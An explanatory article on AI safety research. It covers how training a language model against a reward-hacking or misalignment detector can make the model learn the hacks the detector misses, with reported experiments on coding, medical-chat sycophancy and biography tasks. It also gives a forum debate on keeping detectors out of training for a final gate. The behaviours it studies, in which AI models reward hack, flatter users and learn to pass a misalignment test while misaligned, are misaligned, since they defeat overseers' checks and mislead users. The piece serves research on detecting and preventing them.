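Training against a detector can make the hacks it misses more common, so the share it catches can fall quickly. Suppose a model has two kinds of hack, and 90% of its hacks are of the first kind. The detector catches 95% of the first kind and 10% of the second, or 86.5% of all hacks. Now suppose each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind by the fraction that escapes detection. The detector then catches 38% of the remaining hacks after one round and 12% after two, even though it has not changed.

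A detector that missed 13.5% of hacks at random would keep catching 86.5%, because the model would have no pattern in the misses to learn. Wong and colleagues found something similar when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on coding problems, with ten runs for each set-up. When they used a standard detector's flags as a penalty, the model still hacked in most runs. Simulated detectors that were right 70% or 90% of the time, with random errors, worked as well as the real detectors or better, even though the real ones had been at least as accurate before training.

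An AI judge's accuracy on labelled examples before training was also a poor guide to how well it would work in training. Four judges were about equally accurate, but the model solved 19.4% of the test problems after training with one of them, GLM 5.1, and 12.7% after training with another, Qwen3 235B.

Wong and colleagues got better results by combining more sensitive detection with easier training problems and, when the detector was an AI judge, using a more capable one. In a medical chat task, the improved judge set-up reduced sycophantic agreement by 23.2 percentage points compared with no detector, down to the level of models trained without the flawed reward. In a biography-writing task, it reduced hacking by 86.2 points, while a detector that used the model's internal activations reduced it by only 9. No method removed hacking completely without lowering performance somewhat, and all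 the results come from one small model.

A detector is more useful in a gate if developers keep it out of training. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives an example in which 10% of training attempts produce an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its makers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developers use the test only at the end and discard every model that fails, 50% of the models that pass are aligned. If they train against the test and a misaligned model can easily learn to pass, probably only about 10% of the models that pass are aligned.

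Discarding models is expensive. Only 18% of attempts pass in this example, so each accepted model takes 5.6 training runs on average. Discarding also helps less if aligned models are rarer or the test is weaker. If 1% of attempts produce an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, about 2% of the models that pass are aligned. Developers usually build on attempts that scored well, so the test partly becomes a training signal.

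*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, objects to a blanket rule against training on such measures, because almost every training reward is already somewhat related to alignment, and leaving out a useful measure can make good models rarer and force more retraining. A team with several detectors could train on some and reserve others for the gate. The reserved detectors could still lose accuracy if they share weaknesses with those used in training, as the unused judges did in the coding experiment. Updating the detectors as the model changes may not solve this, since Wang and colleagues warn that models and their evaluators often end up with the same blind spots.
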